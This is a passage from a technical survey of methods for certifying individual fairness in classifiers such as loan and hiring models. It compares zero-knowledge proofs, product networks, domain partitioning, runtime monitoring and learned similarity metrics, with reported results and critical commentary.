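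- Each new region shares the chosen facet with the previous one, which means that exactly one neuron has switched on or off.
- The last facet lies on the decision boundary and the earlier ones do not. On the boundary, the scores for the two labels are equal.
- The bank always chose the nearest facet in the queue.

The bank also proves that it reported the smallest distance over all combinations of protected values and that the customer's label came from the committed network. The proof reveals how many facets the search visited, and the protocol assumes that customers know the network's architecture.

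Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two small hidden layers on three datasets. The times below are averages over 100 people, on one processor without parallel computing. The bank can do the offline part in advance.

| Dataset and hidden layers | Proof for each customer | Offline part | Facets visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 2 and 4 neurons | 1.17 min | 0.67 min | 13 |
| German Credit, 4 and 2 neurons | 4.90 min | 3.61 min | 40 |
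| Default Credit, 2 and 4 neurons | 2.08 min | 1.11 min | 25 |
| Default Credit, 4 and 2 neurons | 3.52 min | 2.31 min | 28 |
| Adult, 4 and 2 neurons | 3.94 min | 1.72 min | 41 |
| Adult, 8 and 2 neurons | 3.94 min | 1.34 min | 38 |

The customer has much less to compute. Checking a proof takes seconds, and the German Credit certificate is 43.5 kilobytes. A bank could accept a few minutes of computation for a loan decision, but the networks are tiny. The bank also has to find a point inside every region and on every facet before it serves any customers. Ten hidden neurons allow at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive neurons, while fifty allow about 10¹⁵. Yadav and colleagues concede that FairProof may not be feasible for very large models and suggest verifying only the final layers.

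### Secret proofs for larger networks

Zhong and colleagues avoid the search through regions by combining zero-knowledge proofs with CROWN. Their system, PANDA, runs CROWN as usual and then proves that each step was correct. For a ReLU, it is enough to show that the upper line meets the graph at both ends of the interval and that the lower line has a valid slope and passes through the origin.

PANDA also handles smooth S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid, which FairProof does not support. A line that bounds the curve from above must do so across a whole interval, but the gap between them can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where their slopes are equal. An S-shaped curve has at most two points with a given slope, so it is enough to check those two points and the two ends.

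PANDA took 226 seconds to produce a proof for the image classifier with 2.9 million parameters, and about 10 seconds to check it. FairProof's networks have around 100 parameters. Zhong and colleagues could obtain only one of them, trained on the Adult dataset. On that network, PANDA took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof, but PANDA's proof was much larger, at 4 megabytes, and took longer to check.

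The comparison favors PANDA in one respect, because the version that Zhong and colleagues tested leaves out the zero-knowledge variants of its components. They warn against using this version to protect a confidential model. They estimate that adding the variants would increase the time by only a small constant factor.

PANDA also replaces the network's numbers with rounded integers. Its proofs cover only the rounded calculation, and Zhong and colleagues have only experimental evidence that the results carry over to the original network. The largest discrepancy was for the FairProof network, which they ran at a lower precision than the others. Its bounds differed from CROWN's by 12.6%. They mention another new system, Azkaban, that bounds the rounding error rigorously but takes longer and produces larger proofs.

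PANDA certifies ordinary robustness at a chosen ε, so a fairness certificate would need one proof for each combination of protected values. The bank wouldn't need a proof for every ε, because it could run CROWN privately at many values of ε and produce a proof only for the largest one that succeeds. Each CROWN run takes less than a second, even for the large classifier.

*FairZK* (2025) reports producing a zero-knowledge fairness proof for a still larger model, with 47 million parameters, in 343 seconds. It does this by calculating fairness from the weights and some aggregate information about the inputs, without using individual records. A loan applicant therefore can't learn from the proof whether someone similar would have received a different decision.

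## Checking all similar pairs in the input space

FairNNV and FairProof check one person at a time, whereas global fairness concerns every pair of similar inputs in the domain. A local check starts from one person's label and looks for a similar input with a different one. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that a global check has no fixed reference point, because both inputs can be anywhere in the domain. A single run of the network can never reveal a violation. For example, if a bank refuses a woman a loan, we can't tell whether that is unfair until we know its decision about a similar man.

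A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates several runs of a program to each other. An ordinary property, such as a score never exceeding 1, concerns each run separately. Most neural network verifiers accept only ordinary properties, so a global certifier has to combine two runs into one.

### Two copies of one network

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) does this with a product network, an idea from program verification. The product network contains two copies of the original and takes two people's records, x and x′, as a single input. If a layer of the original computes Wx + b, the same layer of the product computes both Wx + b and Wx′ + b. All weights between the copies are zero, so neither copy affects the other. A final layer computes the absolute difference between the two labels, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. ReLUs can compute the absolute value exactly, since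 |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

The verifier encodes similarity as two linear conditions on the input for each feature, xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ εᵢ and x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ εᵢ. Fairness then means that the output never exceeds 0, which is an ordinary verification property. Khedr and Shoukry check it with an existing verifier, PeregriNN, which replaces each undecided ReLU with the triangle used for approximate star sets. If the resulting linear problem has no solution, no counterexample exists. Otherwise PeregriNN refines the approximation until it finds a real counterexample or rules one out, so the method is sound and complete.

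Some verifiers accept only a box of inputs and a single output to compare with zero. Boetius and Leue fit the problem to this format by adding two small networks whose weights they set by hand. The first takes a record and a shift of at most ε per feature, and outputs the record and its shifted version. The second takes the results of the network being verified on these two records, and outputs a number that is negative exactly when they violate the requirement.

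Using two copies of the network makes the search larger because it doubles the number of inputs and neurons and can square the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons. Most of Khedr and Shoukry's networks have 40 hidden neurons, so the maximum rises from 2⁴⁰ combinations to 2⁸⁰.

Khedr and Shoukry divided the domain into partitions, one for each combination of categorical values, and counted the partitions without a counterexample. On Adult, with a tolerance of 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1, 99.95% of the local checks around training points passed, but only 66.35% of the partitions did. Part of this gap arises because a single counterexample fails a whole partition. The share of partitions that passed rises from 6.56% at a tolerance of 0.02 to 65.98% at 0.03. A larger tolerance only adds pairs that could fail, so something else must have changed between the two measurements,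 which makes the results for different tolerances hard to compare.

### Why only constant classifiers pass

For any ε above 0, global fairness is much stricter than it appears. Suppose that ε is 500 dollars, and that the bank refuses everyone who earns 20,000 dollars and approves everyone who earns 100,000. The higher income is 160 steps of 500 dollars above the lower one, so the decision must change during some step. The two applicants at the ends of that step are similar but get different decisions.

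The general proof is the same. Assume every numerical feature can take any value in an interval. Let a and b be two inputs with different labels and the same values in all unprotected categories.

1. Change the protected attributes of a to those of b, and call the result a′. Since a and a′ are similar, they form a violating pair if their labels differ.
2. If their labels agree, then a′ and b have different labels and differ only in numerical features. Let D be the largest of these differences and choose a whole number N of at least D/ε.
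3. Consider the points pₖ = a′ + (k/N) × (b − a′) for k from 0 to N. Neighbouring points differ by at most D/N in each feature, which is at most ε, so they are similar.
4. The first point, a′, and the last point, b, have different labels. The label must therefore change between some pₖ and pₖ₊₁, and these two points are a violating pair.

If all unprotected features are numerical, any classifier that uses both labels has a violating pair, so only constant classifiers pass. The proof also works for whole-number features if ε is at least 1, because we can change one feature at a time by one unit. If some unprotected features are categorical, a non-constant classifier can pass. For example, it can give nurses and electricians different labels, because no chain of similar people connects the two occupations. But it must give the same label to all nurses who match on the other unprotected categorical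 features, whatever they earn.

Khedr and Shoukry report a network for the Adult dataset that passes in every partition at a positive tolerance, has an accuracy of 82.34%, and predicts a high income for 17.4% of people. If the numerical features could take their full range in each partition, this network's predictions depend only on the categorical features, and not on age or working hours.

When ε is 0, the chain in step 3 can't start, because similar people have identical unprotected features, including income. The classifier can then put its boundary at any income and pass, as long as the protected attributes don't affect its decision.

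Epsilon-delta fairness also avoids the problem, because each step may change the score by up to δ. A score that rises from 0 to 1 over the 160 steps can pass if δ is at least 1/160. Boetius and Leue describe another option, an extra label for inputs near the boundary that counts as agreeing with every other label. The zone with this label must be wide enough that no similar pair can lie on opposite sides of it.

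### Demanding agreement only from confident predictions

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the labels and a positive ε but ignore uncertain predictions, as Zhao and colleagues do for tree ensembles. Their networks end in a softmax, a function that turns the scores for the labels into probabilities that sum to 1. The confidence of a prediction is the largest of these probabilities. For a threshold κ, the requirement is that

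if x and x′ are similar and the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ have the same label.

A chain of similar people can now cross the boundary, provided that the network's confidence is low within ε of it on both sides.

In the rescaled bank example, similar applicants' scores differ by at most 0.6. Suppose the bank computes its confidence as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the absolute value of the score. When s is 0.6, the confidence is about 0.65. If the bank's confidence in an applicant's decision is above 0.65, all similar applicants get the same decision, so the model passes at κ = 0.65.

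However, the bank could divide every score by 10 without changing any decision. The confidence at the same margin would fall to 0.515, and the model would pass at a much lower threshold. Multiplying the scores by 10 would raise the necessary threshold to about 0.998. A threshold therefore means little unless the confidence matches how often the network is right. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence everywhere can pass without being fair in any useful sense, and leave this problem to research on calibration.

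The method checks the property by using two copies of the network in Marabou, an existing verifier. Marabou can't handle the softmax, so the method approximates it with 35 linear segments. The approximation error is negligible with two labels but can reach about 0.17 with three. It grows with the number of labels, which limits the method to networks with two to five outputs.

The networks in the experiments have up to 50 neurons. For German Credit, Marabou proved fairness with respect to gender and to age at a threshold of 0.5 in 10 to 11 seconds each. The COMPAS network, which has three labels, did much worse. With ethnicity as the protected attribute, Marabou still found a counterexample at a threshold of 0.99, and it took almost three hours to prove fairness at 0.999. The network's actual confidence at the counterexample was 0.969, so the network can be unfair even when it is nearly certain.

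Athavale and colleagues also tested robustness, which requires that small changes to the numerical features not change a confident prediction. Their Adult and law school networks passed for all confidence values above 0.5. But with two labels, confidence exceeds 0.5 everywhere except on the boundary, so the chain argument applies again. These networks probably ignore the numerical features or give nearly everyone the same label. The Adult network's accuracy of 77% fits this explanation, since always predicting a low income does almost as well. The German Credit network passed only above a confidence threshold of 0.75, which is more plausible for a network that uses its numerical features.

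### Linear and kernel models

John and colleagues presented the first verifier for global individual fairness in 2020. They search for a counterexample by minimising f(x) − f(x′) over all similar pairs x and x′ in the domain. A model with a numerical output is fair if the minimum is at least −δ. A proven lower bound of −δ or more is enough to certify the model, even if the exact minimum is unknown.

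For a linear model, both the difference in scores and the similarity conditions are linear. Categories must take whole-number values, so the check is a mixed-integer linear program. Standard solvers find the exact answer but can take exponential time in the worst case. For a linear classifier, John and colleagues minimise the product f(x) × f(x′), which is negative exactly when the two scores have opposite signs.

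Allowing fractional values for a feature such as age makes verification easier. This relaxation is sound, but the verifier may have to discard counterexamples that don't correspond to any valid input.

John and colleagues also studied kernel models, which score an applicant by comparison with stored training cases. With a polynomial kernel, the score f(x) is a polynomial in the features, so the difference between two applicants' scores, f(x) − f(x′), is also a polynomial. They bound this difference from below with sums of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 3 equals (x − 1)² + 2, and a square is never negative, so the polynomial is at least 2. A solver looks for the largest number it can subtract from f(x) − f(x′) and still write the remainder in a form that can't be negative on the domain. Allowing higher-degree polynomials in this form tightens the bound, but nobody knows in advance what degree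 will be enough, so the search may never end.

With a radial kernel, each stored case adds a bump to the score that fades with distance. Two similar people can have clearly different scores only near a positive case and a negative case, so the algorithm solves an easy quadratic problem for every such pair. It ignores scores within 10⁻⁸ of zero, and the main text only sketches why solving these simpler problems is enough. A "no bias" verdict therefore depends on more assumptions for these models than for a linear model.

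The experiments used ε = 0, with eight models of each type on four datasets.

| Model | Proved fair | Counterexample found | Undecided | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Polynomial kernel | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 seconds to 78 minutes |
| Radial kernel | 2 | 6 | 0 | 9 seconds to 28 minutes |

The two slowest polynomial models were for German Credit, which has 20 features. The other models use 8 to 10 features and took less than a minute each, so the sum-of-squares method scales badly with the number of features.

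John and colleagues also ran a random tester with 50,000 samples on the six German Credit models. It found no counterexamples, although the verifier had found counterexamples for two of the models. For one of these two, a radial model, the verifier took 9.5 seconds, while the tester ran for four minutes without finding a counterexample.

### Fairify

For neural networks, Biswas and Rajan first encoded two copies of the network directly as logical conditions, with one copy's score above zero and the other's below, and gave them to Z3. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. With 30 hours per network, it solved the problem for only one of 25 networks.

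Fairify makes the problem smaller before it calls Z3. It first cuts the input domain into parts by dividing wide-ranging features into shorter intervals. With the paper's settings, this gave 510 parts for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult. The network is fair if every part passes and unfair if any part fails. Fairify does not cut features in which similar people may differ, because checking each part separately would miss pairs on opposite sides of the cut.

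Within a small part of the input space, many neurons never become active. Fairify finds some of them with interval bounds and others by using Z3 to check one neuron at a time. Removing these neurons doesn't change any output in that part, so the step is sound. The average share of neurons removed ranged from 11% in one Adult network to 96% in one Bank Marketing network. Fairify then runs Z3 for up to 100 seconds to search the reduced network for a counterexample.

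If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that only seem inactive. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and picks out neurons that never fired and whose values stayed far from those of active neurons. Any resulting certificate covers only the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest using in production. They report that its accuracy did not fall. Since each part can have its own reduced network, the developer would have to deploy several networks and choose one for each applicant. Fairify tried this step in about 14% of cases, and it led to a verdict in about a fifth of those.

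The 25 networks came from the programming site Kaggle and earlier research, and have 10 to 318 neurons. At ε = 0, with 30 minutes per network, Fairify found 19 of them unfair and could not decide the other six. With smaller parts and twice the time, it found counterexamples in three of those six, but it certified none of the 25 networks as a whole.

Many networks had only a few bad regions, however. In one German Credit network, 199 of the 201 parts passed, as did 354 of the 510 in one Bank Marketing network. A developer can use such results to find where a model needs repair. For Adult, Fairify examined less than 5% of the parts of each network, so the partial results show little.

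Some counterexamples also don't resemble any likely applicant. In one Adult network, Fairify removed 86% of the neurons in one part and found a violation after 21 seconds. The two people differ only in race, but both are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week.

Biswas and Rajan also tested looser notions of similarity, for example by letting marital status vary along with race. Fairify found violations in 21 of the 25 networks for one set of these queries and in 22 for another. Other queries covered only a chosen group, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. A certificate for such a group could have been useful, but every completed check again found a violation.

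### Measuring the fair share of the domain

Since nearly every realistic network has some violating pair, a yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish a slightly unfair network from a very unfair one. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) instead computes a lower bound on the share of the domain in which changing the protected attribute leaves the label the same. The method covers ε = 0.

For each part of the domain, FairQuant bounds the network's score twice, once with the protected attribute set to 0 and once with it set to 1. The bounds are symbolic intervals, which use linear formulas in the inputs like the linear relaxation described earlier. There are three possible results:

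- If both ranges lie on the same side of zero, everyone in the part gets the same label after the change, and the part is fair.
- If the ranges lie on opposite sides of zero, the change reverses everyone's label, and the whole part is unfair.
- If either range crosses zero, FairQuant cuts the part in two and tries again.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for hiring. Let m be an interview mark from 1 to 5, e the years of experience from 0 to 5, and s the sex, with 0 for women and 1 for men. The network computes

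h₁ = ReLU(2m + 0.5s + 1.2e)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2m + 0.7s + 0.4e)

score = 0.2h₁ − h₂

and recommends hiring if the score is above zero. There are 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same mark and experience. On the whole domain, the bounds run from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men, so FairQuant can't decide.

To choose where to cut, FairQuant multiplies each feature's largest possible effect on the score by the width of the feature's range. This gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the mark and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so it cuts the mark. For marks of 4 and 5, both score ranges are above zero, so 12 of the 30 pairs are certified fair. A second cut certifies the six pairs with a mark of 3. For the 12 pairs with marks of 1 or 2, direct calculation shows that the network hires the woman and rejects the man in six and treats the other six equally. Of the 30 pairs, 80% are therefore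 fair, and the first two cuts certify 60%.

FairQuant stops cutting after 20 rounds, when a part covers about a millionth of the domain. From round 15 onwards it also tries up to ten random inputs in each part. If it finds a counterexample, it leaves the entire part undecided. Both rules save time but lower the certified share.

Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify on Fairify's 25 networks and seven new ones for COMPAS, with a limit of 30 minutes per network. The protected attribute was gender for Adult, race for COMPAS and age for the other two datasets.

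| Dataset | Networks | Share certified by Fairify | Share certified by FairQuant | Longest FairQuant run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 1% to 77% | 84% to 96% | 71 seconds |
| German Credit | 5 | 0% to 99% | 33% to 99.8% | 32 seconds |
| Adult | 12 | 0% to 0.6% | 19% to 91% | 8 minutes |
| COMPAS | 7 | 0% to 80% | 97% to 98% | 101 seconds |

FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, and Fairify found them in 20, so none of the 32 is globally fair, even at ε = 0. The certified shares are only lower bounds. For the Adult network with 19% certified, FairQuant left the other 81% undecided, so the true fair share could be anywhere from 19% to almost 100%.

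The COMPAS results are weaker evidence of scalability than the size of the largest network suggests. That network has 10,000 hidden neurons, far more than any network in Fairify's own experiments, but the domain seems to contain only 625 pairs. For each of the seven networks, dividing the number of counterexamples by 625 gives exactly the reported unfair share. If so, running a network on all 1,250 records would show whether it treats any pair unfairly, without a certifier. The results for Adult and German Credit are more informative because their domains are far too large to enumerate.

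The shares also treat every combination of features as equally likely. Kim and colleagues note that their method could weight each part of the input space by how common the people in it are, which would bring the figure closer to a share of real applicants.

*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already computed a lower bound of this kind. It encodes fairness as an ordinary property and uses existing verifiers to find people whom the network treats unfairly. These counterexamples and four heuristics then guide its estimate of the share treated fairly. According to Kim and colleagues, DeepGemini relies on Marabou, and its experiments covered networks of up to about 250 hidden neurons. It outperformed the earlier tool Libra, which can take several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons.

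### Tracking the difference between two runs

FairQuant bounds the two scores separately, so it loses information about how they are related. Suppose a network ignores sex. Its scores for a man and a woman with otherwise identical features are always equal, but both ranges contain zero in any part of the input space that the decision boundary crosses. FairQuant has to keep cutting these parts even though no violation is possible. Bounding the difference between the two scores would immediately show that it is zero.

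Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, track how much each neuron's value can differ between the two runs. In the earlier example, one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), and its value lies between 0 and 14. Applying that range to each run separately would allow the two values to differ by as much as 14. But if each input differs by at most 0.1, the sums differ by at most 0.7. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the neuron's two values also differ by at most 0.7.

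The bounds are still approximate, because a difference of 0.7 before the ReLU can become anything from 0 to 0.7 after it. Branch and bound, a standard technique in verification, tightens such bounds by splitting the problem into cases. Most verifiers split on whether a neuron is active. SABRE, Fukuda and colleagues' tool, splits on which of the two runs has the larger value at that neuron. Each case adds one linear condition, and a linear program then bounds the difference between the outputs. In a small example, splitting on whether a neuron is active gives a range from −0.15 to 0.15 for this difference, while splitting on which run has the larger value gives −0.067 to 0.15.

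Solving both cases for every candidate neuron would take too long, so to choose a neuron, SABRE estimates the benefit of each split from a dual form of the linear program, which expresses the bound as a sum with separate terms for each neuron. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems with networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. It solved more problems in less time than methods that split on individual neurons.

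SABRE is sound but incomplete. Even after many splits on differences, it approximates the neurons in each run, so it can fail to certify a network that meets the requirement. Its experiments cover epsilon-delta global robustness, with no protected attributes. To certify fairness, a user would have to let the protected attribute differ freely between the two runs, which would allow larger differences from the first layer onwards and probably loosen the bounds.

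### Watching decisions as they happen

Another response is to check only the people who apply. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness for a record of decisions instead of for a model. A record is fair if no two similar people in it received different decisions. The paper's tool, Clemont, checks this condition after each decision a deployed model makes.

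Clemont stores every past input with its output. When a new decision arrives, it searches for all stored inputs that are similar to the new one but have a different output. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and returns the full list for a person to examine. For example, if a bank refuses a woman today, Clemont finds every similar man the bank approved in previous months.

The simplest search compares each new applicant with all earlier ones. For n stored decisions and d features, each search takes time proportional to d × n, and processing a record of 10,000 decisions this way takes about 50 million comparisons in total. Clemont can also use an index such as a k-d tree, which repeatedly divides the stored points in half so that a search can skip distant regions. When there are few similar cases to report, the search time grows as n to the power 1 − 1/d. This helps a lot with two features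 but very little with 20, where searching a million stored decisions could still require about half a million comparisons. Clemont rebuilds the index periodically to include new decisions. It can also store the decisions in binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure from hardware verification.

Clemont's search does not depend on the model's size, because it uses only inputs and outputs. Gupta and colleagues ran it on models with more than 350 million parameters and inputs with about 150,000 dimensions, and it took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision. They report that methods that analyse the network itself usually fail above 1,000 neurons. Clemont also found many violations in models trained to be robust, although this training reduced the number of violations considerably.

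A violation in the record involves two real people and proves that the model is not globally fair. Gupta and colleagues show that a record without violations does not imply global fairness, because the violating pairs may not have applied yet. Nor does such a record give any individual a local certificate. If no man similar to a particular woman has ever applied, Clemont cannot compare her decision with a similar man's, and this is most likely where one group rarely applies. Clemont also raises an alarm only after the second of the two decisions, when the difference may already have harmed one of the applicants.

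Choosing ε is difficult here too. At ε = 0, Clemont compares only people who match in every unprotected feature, and two such people may almost never apply. A larger ε gives it more pairs to compare, but as the record grows, more pairs will lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Many alarms will then concern two people of the same sex and race whose incomes fall just above and just below the cut-off.

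## Similarity learned from data, images and text

Most of the certifiers above define similarity one feature at a time, so each feature may vary independently up to its own limit. This works badly when features are related. Suppose the bank also considers years in the current job, and its female customers tend to have both lower incomes and fewer years, partly because of career breaks. An auditor may want to compare a woman with a man who has slightly more of both, but not with a man who has more income and fewer years. If the differences are equally large, a box centred on the woman's record contains either both men or neither. Similarity is even harder to define for photographs and sentences, since no single pixel records a person's skin tone. Researchers therefore learn similarity from data, and the certifier has to handle whatever shape the learned set of similar inputs takes.

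### A distance that follows correlations

Benussi and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations between features into account:

d(x′, x″) = √( (x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″) ).

S is a matrix learned from data. If S has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is the Euclidean distance. Entries off the diagonal make the effect of one feature depend on another. In the bank example, let a be the difference in income and b the difference in years, both rescaled, and suppose the learned distance is

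√(13a² − 24ab + 13b²).

A man with 0.1 more in both income and years is at distance 0.14 from the woman. A man with 0.1 more in income and 0.1 less in years is at distance 0.71. With ε = 0.2, only the first man counts as similar to her.

They certify global epsilon-delta fairness. They look for δmax, the largest difference in the network's output between any two inputs in the domain at distance ε or less. The network is fair for every δ of at least δmax. A mixed-integer linear program could search for this maximum, but it allows only linear constraints over continuous and integer variables, while the distance is quadratic and the network is nonlinear.

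For the distance, Benussi and colleagues change the coordinates. Let u₁ to uₙ be the eigenvectors of S, the perpendicular directions in which S only stretches, and λ₁ to λₙ the corresponding eigenvalues. The similarity condition becomes

λ₁(u₁ · (x′ − x″))² + … + λₙ(uₙ · (x′ − x″))² ≤ ε².

No term is negative, so each must be at most ε² on its own, which gives the linear conditions

|uᵢ · (x′ − x″)| ≤ ε/√λᵢ.

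In the example, the eigenvalue is 1 in the direction where income and years rise together and 25 in the direction where one rises and the other falls, so the limits are 0.2 and 0.04. These limits form a tilted rectangle around the ellipse of similar people, and the method uses the rectangle instead of the ellipse. The rectangle's corners add pairs that can be up to √n times farther apart than the definition of similarity allows, where n is the number of features (about 4.5 times with 20 features). The method remains sound because the rectangle contains the whole ellipse, but the extra pairs can make the bound too large.

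The activation functions need similar treatment. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its encoding is exact. But a network that outputs a probability usually ends in a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The certifier could drop the sigmoid if only the label mattered, but it has to keep it here because the same difference in score can give very different differences in probability. Scores of 0 and 1 give probabilities 0.23 apart, while scores of 4 and 5 give probabilities 0.011 apart. Benussi and colleagues divide the range of z into short intervals and enclose the curve in each between a chord and a tangent. Between 0 and 2, for example, the chord is at most 0.041 below the sigmoid. Splitting the interval at 1 reduces the largest gap to 0.012.

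The program contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and 0-or-1 variables that select which piece of each activation function applies. Its maximum, δ*, is at least δmax. The solver tightens an upper and a lower bound on δ*, so a user can stop it at any time and use the current upper bound as a certificate. The lower bound is not evidence of unfairness, because the pair that produces it may lie in a corner of the rectangle or depend on the gap between a curve and its straight pieces.

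In the main experiments, the networks had one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons and no access to the sensitive features, and the solver had a limit of 180 seconds. Benussi and colleagues also report certificates for networks with up to thousands of neurons. As expected, δ* rose with ε. At ε = 0.25 it was above 0.5 for every model in the main experiments. Because δ* is only an upper bound, this shows that the certificates are weak at that ε. Benussi and colleagues interpret it as similar people ending up on opposite sides of a cut-off at 0.5. That would follow if the probabilities for two similar people differed by more than 0.5, but the bound doesn't show that any such pair exists. Deeper networks tended to have a smaller δ*, the reverse of the usual finding for adversarial robustness. Benussi and colleagues suggest that the output of a deeper network depends less on any single feature, and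 they call for more research on when this holds.

### From a sample to nearby populations

In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) propose a guarantee between a global certificate, which covers even people who will never apply, and a local one, which covers only the people tested. Their guarantee covers a sample of people and every population sufficiently close to that sample.

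They first make the local check cheaper by enclosing the Mahalanobis ellipse in an ordinary box. In Benussi and colleagues' notation, the tightest such box extends

ε × √((S⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)

on either side of the person in feature i, where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. A certifier can then use fast interval bounds and needs no mixed-integer program. The price is precision. In the bank example, the box extends 0.144 each way in both income and years, so it again contains the man with 0.1 more income and 0.1 less in years, whom the learned distance excluded. Its area is 2.6 times that of the tilted rectangle. The learned distance still determines how wide the box is in each feature, but no longer which changes may occur together.

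Let G(x) be the largest difference between the network's output for x and its output for anyone similar to x. Distributional individual fairness requires the average of G to be at most δ in every population within Wasserstein distance γ of the sample. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance people must move to turn one population into the other. (Wicker and colleagues swap ε and δ.)

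Suppose a sample of four applicants has G values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10, with an average of 0.04. If γ is 0.05, the four may move by a total of 0.2, and one of them may move by the full amount. If this raises the last applicant's G to 0.5, the average becomes 0.14. The certifier has to find the worst way to divide the total among the applicants. Wicker and colleagues compute an upper bound on the resulting average instead of its exact value. They can do this because everyone similar to a person who has moved still lies within a wider box around that person's original position.

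They report that this approach can certify networks several orders of magnitude larger than those in earlier work. But the guarantee applies to an average, not to each person. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0, the four applicants above pass, although one has a G of 0.10. The certificate also doesn't cover next year's applicants if they differ from the sample by more than γ, and a larger γ makes the bound harder to satisfy.

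### Encoding similar people into a small box

Ruoss and colleagues transform people's records so that a plain box can again describe the similar set, whereas a learned distance leaves the records unchanged and gives the set a more complicated shape. They divide the task between a data producer, who holds the records, and a data consumer, who wants to make predictions. The producer trains an encoder f, a network that turns a record x into a list of numbers z = f(x), called its latent representation. Training pushes the representations of similar people close together. The consumer trains a classifier h on these representations, so the complete model is M(x) = h(f(x)).

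For each person x with similar set S(x), the producer computes how far any similar person's representation can be from z:

r = max ‖f(x′) − z‖∞ over all x′ in S(x).

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest difference in any single coordinate. The producer passes z and r to the consumer, who checks whether h gives the same label to every point in the box B, the set of all points within r of z in every coordinate. If it does, the theorem guarantees that M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in S(x).

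For any x′ in S(x), the definition of r means that f(x′) differs from z by at most r in each coordinate, so f(x′) lies in B. Since z also lies in B, h gives both the same label, so M(x′) = M(x).

The consumer therefore needs only to run an ordinary robustness check, without seeing the original record or the similarity rule. But the consumer must trust the producer's r, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious producer defeats the method.

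Separating the two calculations can also prevent the consumer from certifying people whom the model treats fairly. Suppose the encoder maps a woman to (0.50, 0.20) and maps people similar to her to points where both coordinates are higher or lower by the same amount, up to 0.03. The consumer approves a loan if the first coordinate minus the second is above 0.27. This difference is 0.30 for everyone similar to her, so the model is fair to her. But the box around these points also contains (0.47, 0.23), where the difference is only 0.24, so the consumer can't certify her.

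Ruoss and colleagues compute r with a mixed-integer program. Like Silva, the program excludes people with two races or none. The encoding is exact and uses 0-or-1 variables to record whether each ReLU is active. The program runs once for each coordinate of z, which means 20 times in the main experiments. Certification takes 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset.

The table compares an ordinary encoder with one trained for fairness under the CAT + NOISE relation, which allows numerical and protected attributes to change together. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

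| Dataset | Certified, ordinary and fair encoder | Accuracy, ordinary and fair | Balanced accuracy, ordinary and fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% and 97.6% | 83.3% and 81.3% | 74.7% and 70.8% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% and 75.6% | 65.6% and 63.7% | 64.9% and 62.5% |
| Crime | 6.2% and 63.3% | 84.4% and 81.5% | 84.4% and 81.7% |
| German Credit | 68.0% and 95.5% | 76.0% and 70.0% | 69.2% and 49.8% |
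| Health | 24.7% and 97.3% | 80.7% and 80.7% | 77.2% and 76.5% |
| Law School | 11.6% and 28.9% | 84.4% and 84.5% | 76.1% and 75.5% |

The best result is on Health, where the method gives almost four times as many certificates as the ordinary encoder, with no loss of accuracy. The 95.5% certified on German Credit is poor evidence that a useful classifier can be fair, because the model's balanced accuracy is no better than chance. In that test set, 71% of people have the same label, and the model is slightly less accurate than one that gives everybody that label. When only the protected categories may change, the method certifies everyone in the test sets of Adult, COMPAS, Crime and German Credit, with accuracy within a percentage point of the ordinary encoder's.

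A producer may not know what consumers will want to predict. To test this case, Ruoss and colleagues trained an encoder on Health to preserve as much of the original record as possible, then used its output to predict five groups of diagnoses not used in training. They could certify between 86.1% and 98.4% of patients, depending on the group. But the groups with more certified patients had lower balanced accuracy, falling from 70.8% for the group with the fewest to 56.0% for the group with the most. Some of the apparent success in transferring fairness probably comes from classifiers that rarely predict the less common label.

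Larger encoders make the exact program slow. With 200 hidden neurons and 200 coordinates in z, it took 31.9 seconds per person on Adult and certified 92.6% of people when only numerical features could vary. Replacing the whole-number choices with a linear relaxation cut the time to 1.13 seconds, and the certified share fell only slightly, to 91.4%.

### Photographs that differ in one attribute

Even the producer's first step fails for a photograph, because nobody can write a rule about pixels that describes the same person with paler skin. A small box around the pixel values contains slightly noisy copies of the photograph, but no image of that person with paler skin. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) defines the similar set using a generative model called Glow, which converts an image into a latent code and can convert the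 code back into exactly the same image. Codes that do not come from a photograph usually decode to new, realistic images.

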